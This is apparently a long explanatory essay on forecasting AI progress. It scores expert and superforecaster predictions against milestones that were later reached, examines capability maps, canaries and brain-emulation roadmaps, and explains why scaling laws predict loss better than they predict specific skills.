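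Changing the definition of the milestone barely changed the date experts forecast. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. This should have produced an earlier date than the 2016 question, which was about the much harder milestone of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2019 forecast was 2060, and the 2016 forecast, recalculated by the same method, was 2058. Many respondents seem to have answered a vaguer question about when AI will be very advanced.

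The wording of a question can affect the predicted order of the milestones as well as their dates, because it does not shift every date by the same proportion. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts in a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the two question formats on ten milestones. Asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five milestones, earlier forecasts for two and the same forecast for three.

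### Scoring the milestones

The table below compares ten forecasts with what happened. It ranks the seven milestones from 2016 separately from the three from 2023.

| Survey | Milestone | Forecast year | Year reached | Forecast rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not yet | 2 | 7 |
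| 2016 | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | 2022 | 3 | 3 |
| 2016 | Write simple algorithms in the Python language | 2024 | 2021 | 4 | 2 |
| 2016 | Write a good history essay for high school | 2026 | 2023 | 5 | 4 |
| 2016 | Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | 6 | 5 |
| 2016 | Prove theorems fit for the top journals | 2059 | 2026, on a generous reading | 7 | 6 |
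| 2023 | Build a website that takes payments | 2028 or sooner | By early 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not yet | 2 | 3 |
| 2023 | Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | 2026 | 3 | 2 |

The dates for milestones reached by 2023 come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which the essayist Alexander graded the whole 2016 list. The Putnam date refers to DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best student scored 90.

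The rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders of the seven milestones from 2016 is a mediocre 0.43, on a scale from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Laundry causes nearly all the disagreement. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.94, and the only remaining error is that code came slightly before transcription, which the experts had placed months apart. The experts did much worse on timing. Poker, speech, code and essays came one to three years earlier than forecast, the Putnam contest 25 years earlier and publishable theorems about 33 years earlier.

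In 2023, AI researchers expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved a famous mathematical problem, but the mathematics came first. Survey respondents also expected other jobs to be automated before their own. In 2016, respondents from each major region expected surgeons' work to become automatable decades before AI research. In 2023, the occupations that respondents named as among the last to be automated were most often in computer and mathematical work.

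Seven milestones are too few to show whether the experts predicted the order well, and these seven have clearer outcomes than most. Levermore scored the forecasts for all 32 milestones as of February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten of them. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.81, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

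The experts scored 0.21. When Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the experts knew something about the order, though he tried only one random assignment. AI reached four of the eight milestones that the experts had given at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the proportion that came true, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that proportion in 2016, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down probably worsened the experts' score somewhat. Still, the experts' knowledge of which milestones would come first improved their score only a little.

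Levermore also found that text and code had progressed faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The experts thought superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds was the most likely early success, but AI had still not achieved it when Alexander wrote in 2023.

### The failure of the 2022 survey

Alexander was at first impressed by the 2016 forecasts. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the experts predicted and six came later, and the experts predicted the exact year for the history essay, 2023. But that exact match depends on the format of the question. Alexander used only the answers of people who named years. The combined forecast, which also includes people who gave probabilities, was 2026.

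Experts in the 2022 survey then did badly on the same list. By early 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the experts predicted, and eight fell outside the range in which they were 90% confident. AI had already reached some of these before the survey. For example, respondents expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. They might have assumed the question meant something harder, since a survey wouldn't normally ask about a feat AI had already achieved. But that can't explain their predictions for the five milestones that AI reached with ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take four to ten years.

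Alexander suspects that people choose an interval that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, whatever year it is. If they always answer six years for a problem that seems "hard but not impossible", and it is solved in 2022, their forecast looks brilliant if they made it in 2016 but foolish if they made it in 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between what would happen if people kept to a fixed date and if they kept to a fixed interval. A later version of the 2023 survey paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 15 of 18 forecasts had moved later since 2016 and three had moved earlier.

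Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order forecast in 2022 and the order in which the milestones arrived. That is very low, but the forecasts contained little order to test, because 16 of the 32 milestones in his table have the same forecast date, 2027, exactly five years after the survey.

The 2022 respondents corrected one large error. Among those who named years, the forecast for the Putnam contest moved from 2051 to 2027, only two years after the actual date.

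### Milestones with disputed outcomes

Some of these scores depend on who is judging. Alexander counted the history essay as done in 2023, but in February of that year Levermore marked it as not done. The essay must earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, so the result depends partly on which detector is used.

The theorem milestone requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. The famous proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked, so on a strict reading AI has not yet reached the milestone. On that reading, the experts were right to put it last, though the laundry milestone would tie with it. The 2023 milestone about famous open problems requires AI to solve one from a list without further human input. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem seems to qualify, but that depends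 on how much people helped and on what counts as help.

The StarCraft II milestone is harder to grade. It requires a program to beat the best players at least half the time while working from a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league, above 99.8% of ranked players, but it received its information through a special interface.

The surveys asked what was feasible, so a milestone may be within reach even if nobody has reached it. One milestone is beating the best Go players after training on no more games than a professional plays. Lee Sedol played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo trained on perhaps a hundred million. If no laboratory has tried hard to meet this milestone, the lack of success is only weak evidence that AI can't. The lack of a robot that folds clothes as fast as a shop worker is better evidence of a real limit, since such a robot would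 have obvious buyers.

### Superforecasters and expert panels

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practised forecasting. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting competitions, mostly about politics and economics. One might expect them to avoid mistakes such as answering "five years" to every question.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how well experts predict AI progress in a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another with written arguments. Both groups underestimated progress on all three benchmarks mentioned in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (knowledge of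 many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

Broader evidence comes from Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions and gives more weight to users with good records. Alexander cites an analysis that compared Metaculus forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88, about 30% less, on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

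In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, years earlier than the median expert expected.

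The experts were too cautious, but only by about three problems. The test had just 15, so their forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and the actual score of 33% meant five. The earlier leading models had solved three different problems between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's year-end forecast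 and was within 20 minutes of the experts'.

The experts' forecast was reasonable, since it in effect extended the old trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had found for 2019 to 2025. But AI made most of the year's expected progress in one step. The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. If the same rate continued, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected this in 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Experts may have expected a slowdown, or they may again have treated a familiar interval as a forecast.

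LEAP's superforecasters and experts usually give similar answers. When they differed in late 2025, experts tended to expect more progress. But by May 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach the eight-hour horizon sooner than experts did. They also gave a slightly earlier date, 2047 instead of 2050, for when a majority of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

### The AI 2025 survey

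Forecasters did better in a survey in which 413 people predicted, at the start of 2025, that year's benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks overall, but they underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns.

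Forecasts erred in different directions on different benchmarks, so someone who expected AI progress to be uniformly fast or slow would have been wrong on at least one. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose faster than the group predicted. Some of the project's staff, who generally expect rapid progress and ranked high overall, overestimated scores on two other tests. Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth, made his least accurate forecast on SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI to fix real software bugs. Two colleagues made theirs on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks.

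This group may have done better than the LEAP panel did on hard coding problems for several reasons. People who volunteer for a survey about AI benchmarks probably follow them closely. Two-thirds of the participants made their forecasts after OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose test scores revealed much about the coming year. One year is also a short period, so current scores and recent trends are a useful guide.

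The participants' accuracy over one year does not show which of their longer forecasts is right. Half of them expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, and they did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project notes that a naive reading would put AI on course for 2030, because a group that was right about benchmarks also had 2030 as its median forecast.

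### A disputed question in the LEAP survey

LEAP also asked respondents which of three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, would best match reality at the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario described AI stalling, which Bouchard argued could make respondents treat substantial progress as the minimum.

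Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied that anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. Murphy added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Pessimists therefore had an option, but the scenarios may still have influenced people's expectations. To test this, the institute would have to give different scenarios to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Murphy said LEAP includes tests of framing.

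Bouchard's second objection led the institute to correct its report in December 2025. To make the question possible to score, the institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% probability that rapid progress would occur. But an expert could be almost certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had. The report now gives the 23% as the expected share of panellists.

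Each scenario also bundles many capabilities and so assumes that they arrive together, which weakens it as a guide to what comes next. In the slow scenario, household robots can do simple chores, but AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human work. By the end of 2026, AI had settled famous problems in mathematics, although early that year it still could not do basic housework through a robot. Panellists choosing a scenario in 2030 may find that AI is far beyond the slow one in some respects and short of it in others.

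## Can the order be worked out from what each capability requires?

Surveys produce dates but few reasons for them. Researchers can also start from a target, such as AI that can do any office job, and work backwards. They list the abilities and technologies the target needs, map which depend on which, and watch those that many others depend on. These maps help identify what a system lacks, but they have been less reliable as forecasts because developers have repeatedly reached a target without a component that experts thought essential.

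### Canaries

Coal miners once carried canaries, which collapsed from toxic gas before people noticed it. Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), propose looking for similar warnings in AI research, meaning advances that make many later ones possible. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts list milestones on the way to a chosen event. A machine-learning researcher is no expert on what human-level AI requires, but does know what today's methods can't do. A psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone.
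2. The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The group can also give it the stronger meaning that B is impossible without A. They discuss their disagreements and vote if necessary.
3. They choose the canaries. These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that every route to some important later milestone must pass through.

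One of their examples is election manipulation. The organisers would ask people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. If the campaigners say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, language experts would map what a more convincing bot needs. Sentiment analysis, which detects the emotion in a text, might turn out to be a canary.

The other illustration is AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience about the limits of machine learning, and their answers supplied the milestones. The resulting map suggested three canaries:

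- Representations that separate the different features of an input and can attach values to variables, as algebra does with x. Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory would all depend on these.
- Flexible memory, which would allow a system to keep learning and to revise old interpretations.
- The ability to use concepts that aren't directly visible in a scene, such as number or a person's intentions.

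Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves to show how the method works. The milestones came from 25 experts, but the map doesn't include those experts' views on how the milestones connect. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which recommends causal maps to AI developers, nevertheless says that Cremer and Whittlestone "found" the three canaries.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is an AI that can keep a small firm's books for a year without supervision. The table uses imaginary dates to show how a map produces a forecast.

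| Component | What it requires | Extra time needed | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a screen reliably | – | – | 2027 |
| Operate accounting software | Screen reading | 1 year | 2028 |
| Find and correct its own mistakes | Screen reading | 2 years | 2029 |
| Remember what it learns at the firm | – | – | 2032 |
| Keep and search written notes | – | – | 2028 |
| Keep the books unsupervised | Software, self-correction, and memory | 1 year | 2033 |

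The bookkeeper needs software skills, self-correction and memory, so its arrival date depends on the slowest of the three. Memory is the slowest, arriving in 2032, and combining the components takes another year, so the bookkeeper arrives in 2033. Faster progress elsewhere would not bring that date forward, and screen reading could slip by three years, to 2030, without delaying it. But screen reading has the most outgoing arrows, so someone who chose canaries by counting arrows would watch it and ignore memory.

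Now suppose that written notes can replace memory. The bookkeeper then needs only one of the two, and notes arrive first, in 2028. Self-correction, which arrives in 2029, becomes the slowest branch, so the bookkeeper arrives in 2030. Notes come four years before memory, but the bookkeeper arrives only three years earlier because it still has to wait for self-correction.

Uncertainty about when each component will be ready also affects the forecast. If a capability requires three components, each with an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2029, the chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5%. Using the latest of the experts' median dates would therefore give a forecast that is too early. If either of two such components would be enough, the chance that at least one is ready is 75%, so a forecast based on the median dates would be too late. In practice the chances are probably linked,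 because the same advances improve many abilities, and this brings both figures closer to 50%.

The forecast date will also be too early if the map leaves out a requirement, and too late if it leaves out a substitute for one.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is a route to human-level machine intelligence that avoids most of AI research. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model of its cells and connections, and run it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned discussions at a 2007 Oxford workshop into a roadmap. They argued that builders would have to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not how the whole produces intelligence. That makes the requirements much easier to list than those for AI.

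The roadmap divides the goal into scanning, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model. It splits these into 20 capabilities, from preserving brain tissue to simulating a body for the brain to control. Its milestones run from a worm to an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and a human. Most workshop participants thought the model would have to represent individual neurons with their electrical or chemical states, which would require scanning tissue at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

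Sandberg and Bostrom found few strict dependencies among the 20 capabilities, so researchers could work on nearly all of them at once. The capabilities differed in who would pay for them. Businesses and gamers would pay for faster computers regardless of any interest in brain emulation, and research budgets would cover better microscopes. Hardly anyone outside brain emulation needed to scan huge volumes of tissue or work out from an image how a neuron behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom considered these capabilities the hardest to forecast and the most in need of support.

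That judgement has held up well. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe very uneven progress:

- **Simulation:** Research teams have run models approaching the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified neurons. One leading chip can calculate fast enough for a mouse brain, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs one to two terabytes.
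- **Structure:** Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish, partly because AI now traces neurons through the images. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons.
- **Function:** Recordings capture roughly 100 times as much data per second as in 2008. Still, nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, recordings cover only about half.

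At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a young fish. Measuring function may be a worse obstacle than cost, because neural activity has to be recorded in a living brain, whereas a dead one can be imaged for years. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to cover only part of any large brain for the foreseeable future. They propose using small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. The 2008 roadmap listed this as a milestone, and nobody has reached it.

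Completing one component that a capability requires does not guarantee that the capability will soon follow. Scientists published the wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but almost 40 years later computer models reproduced only some of the worm's behaviour.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that brain emulation had a well-defined goal, while nobody could clearly measure how far AI was from success. But AI has since advanced much faster. It has attracted enormous investment, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

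### What AI systems still lack

To map the route to general AI, we first need to divide intelligence into parts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test results, and makes each worth ten points.

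| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because developers stop changing a model's connections when training ends, so it can't learn from its work as an employee does. It can only keep recent material in its context window, the text it can process at once, or look things up in files. The blog post *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

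Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strong ability covers for a missing one and makes the system look more general than it is. They argued that long context windows would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Workarounds have worked better than that suggests. Models did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when the software around them preserved their reasoning between moves, and agents kept large software projects going for days. But in software the code and tests record what has happened so far, while much of what a bookkeeper learns about a firm is never written down. Whether notes can replace memory may therefore depend on the job, and in the worked example the forecast shifts by three years depending on whether they can.

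Perception is another weak component. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning on which people average 88.9%. On IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Models also did worse than most people on Raven's matrices, a visual intelligence test that involves completing patterns. When the researchers described the same patterns in words, the top models gained 15 to 40 points and beat most people. The models reasoned well enough but had trouble seeing the patterns, a distinction that a single score for the test would have hidden.

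Models are also only partly reliable. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, which tests recall of specific facts without internet access. Anthropic's models made things up far less often, which suggests known methods can reduce the problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left movement and touch off their list of abilities, so an AI could score 100 and still be unable to load a dishwasher. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also omits the ability to act autonomously. But it credits the definition with using ten abilities that psychologists fixed in advance, which prevents a company from passing by picking the ones its model happens to be good at.

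Other lists only partly overlap. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a sceptical forum post, names hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and argues that language models have made no progress on any of them. The ARC-AGI-3 results make that claim hard to defend for planning and generalisation, even if developers trained their models on similar games.

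Adding up the points can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, yet a model with no long-term memory could score 90. They warn that such a model would suffer from a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to averaging. Multiplying the scores would expose the weakness, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, so the result would not show the two years of progress between them. Adding suits tasks where other abilities can make up for a missing one, and multiplying suits tasks that need every ability.

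Later models' progress on this scale is hard to judge. In August 2026 the definition's official page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the old scores in November. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose from 150 for GPT-5 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This rise confirms general progress but can't show whether the models' memory improved.

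Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja expressed more confidence in this forecast after seeing newer models. The forecast depends heavily on memory, because a model with full marks for everything else would still need five of the ten points for storing memories to reach 95. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to supply the other components, but they expect memory to require a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. This is an informed guess, but the size of a breakthrough is difficult to judge in advance.

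These gaps offer little reassurance about specific dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to attack power grids or engineer a pandemic could arrive before AGI. Each of these dangerous capabilities needs its own list of prerequisites, which would leave out some of the ten abilities, such as musical judgement.

### Requirements that AI bypassed

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. People rely on judgement at the chessboard because they can't search that fast. Hofstadter had assumed that machines would need what human players need.

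A similar thing happened with language. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what "it" refers to, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Many researchers expected that a program would need common-sense knowledge, and explicit reasoning about that knowledge, to pass. The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58% right. By 2019, language models trained mostly to predict missing words were scoring above 90% without any hand-built store of common sense.

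Deep Blue lacked general intelligence altogether, whereas the language models lacked the expected method but may have picked up some common sense from text. If they did, common sense was a real requirement, and only the way they met it was a surprise. A map of the abilities required should therefore stay accurate longer than a map of the techniques used to achieve them.

The map in *Artificial Canaries* can now be tested the same way. Its link between memory and continual learning looks sound, since GPT-5 had neither. Models have also mastered grammar and mathematics, as one would expect if they had acquired representations that can handle variables. But it is hard to tell from outside whether a model has such representations, and people noticed the mathematics first, so this canary could not have served as an early warning.

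Canaries that are easy to observe can still be hard to interpret. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed three: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex questions. Conversation systems reached the public within three years, while driverless taxis still serve only certain areas. Readers of the article would have seen one canary appear fully and another partly, with no rule for what to conclude.

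ARC-AGI-3 had the same problem in 2026. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that the researcher François Chollet would regard any rapid rise in scores as real progress towards AGI. Scores rose rapidly within six months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, but he had already said so in the spring, when scores were near zero. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who made a similar claim, had specified a test or definition. ARC Prize itself cautioned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test is of limited use as a warning if people haven't agreed beforehand what its scores would mean.

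### Components that nobody had listed

Maps also omit components whose importance only becomes clear later. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, mainly as a better way to translate text. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so chips can do much of the work in parallel and developers can train far larger models on far more text. Within a few years the design had spread to general-purpose language models, image recognition and the prediction of protein structures.

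Someone drawing a map in 2016 could have included "understand language" but not the transformer. Even in 2017, they could easily have classed the transformer as just a translation method. Dafoe gives older examples of how hard it is to foresee important advances or recognize them early. After Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, it took about ten years to get a convincing demonstration and a major funder. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later.

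### The case for drawing maps anyway

Cremer and Whittlestone accept that their maps will contain mistakes, but argue that researchers already rely on private maps whenever they choose one project over another, and that drawing a map exposes those assumptions to criticism. Without one, governments would have to act on individual experts' guesses, which Cremer and Whittlestone expect to be wrong more often. They would also set a low bar for calling something a canary, because monitoring a false alarm does less harm than missing a real one. They acknowledge that a bad map can draw attention away from more important problems, and that a good one can show developers what to build next.

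A defender could add that a single trick was enough for chess and pronoun puzzles because they were narrow targets. An AI that has to do every part of an office job has fewer shortcuts, since a trick that works for invoices won't help with an angry customer. This is reasonable, but language models weaken the argument, because one training method improved their grammar, translation and coding together.

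If an arrow from A to B means only that A helps with B, Deep Blue does not refute the map, but the map no longer gives an earliest date for B. If the arrow means that B is impossible without A, the map does give an earliest date, but a single shortcut that reaches B without A can prove it wrong. Reading the arrow as a strict requirement is safest where the requirement is physical. For example, storing a scan of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) before compression. Better software can reduce the storage needed, but an emulation built from such a scan cannot be made until somebody can store and process the data.

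## What do computing power and other inputs reveal about what comes next?

Every capability of a modern AI system takes computing power, which is much easier to measure than common sense or memory. Forecasters can therefore estimate how much computation a capability needs and when a developer will be able to afford it. This approach is quite good at forecasting how accurately a model will predict text, but much less reliable at forecasting which skills the model will have. The best-known forecast made this way put transformative AI around 2050, which now looks about twenty years too late.

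### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −ln p. The loss is close to 0 when p is close to 1, and about 2.3 when p is 10%. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of a network's connections). They found that loss falls as a power law, so multiplying an input by a fixed factor cuts the loss by a fixed percentage, as long as no other input is scarce. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Using ten times the computation, divided well between model size and training, multiplied it by 0.89. The trend for compute held over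 eight orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's depth had little effect on the loss.

A pure power law would eventually take the loss to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants and got L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. The table applies their version to three models. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The last column, e^−L, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens.

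| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 14% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | – | 1.82 | 16% |

Each model uses 100 times as much computation as the one before. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18.

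The original constants were wrong because the curve-fitting program stopped too early. They implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for its own model, Chinchilla. Extrapolation is risky even with sound constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla method on models larger than those used to fit it, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of the data, since the slope can differ between experimental settings.

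### Why smooth loss does not show which skill comes next

The formula predicts that loss will fall from 2.13 to 1.96, but not which new abilities the larger model will have. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in a single skill can barely affect it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives these answers rises from 10% to 100%. Its overall loss would fall by only 0.00002.

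In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such abilities can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. On some arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed near zero through several increases in model size and then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, developers may get no warning from smaller models.

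Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that harsh scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits and the test gives no credit unless all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement in arithmetic looked much smoother.

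This is a good reply to the claim that jumps are inherently unpredictable, but the jumps can still matter in practice. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so for the accountant the ability does arrive suddenly. Forecasters can predict its arrival only if they know which smaller steps to measure, and those steps are easy to identify for addition but hard to identify for something like managing a project.

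Researchers have tried to predict "downstream" scores, meaning results on tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) describes the usual method as having two steps. Researchers first use training compute to predict a smoother quantity, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and then use that quantity to predict accuracy. The probability can rise while accuracy is still no better than guessing, so it may give an early sign of progress. The paper instead proposes predicting accuracy directly from training compute.

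Attempts to predict task scores from scale have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined earlier data and found that scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some scores rise steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse. Its method trains a neural network to continue each curve instead of choosing one formula for all of them. The average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the standard S-shaped curves.

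Part of the error in these predictions comes from the tests themselves. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes an attempt to use smaller models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. Predictions were worse on tasks where the large model's score fluctuated more near the end of training, and this noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in prediction error between tasks.

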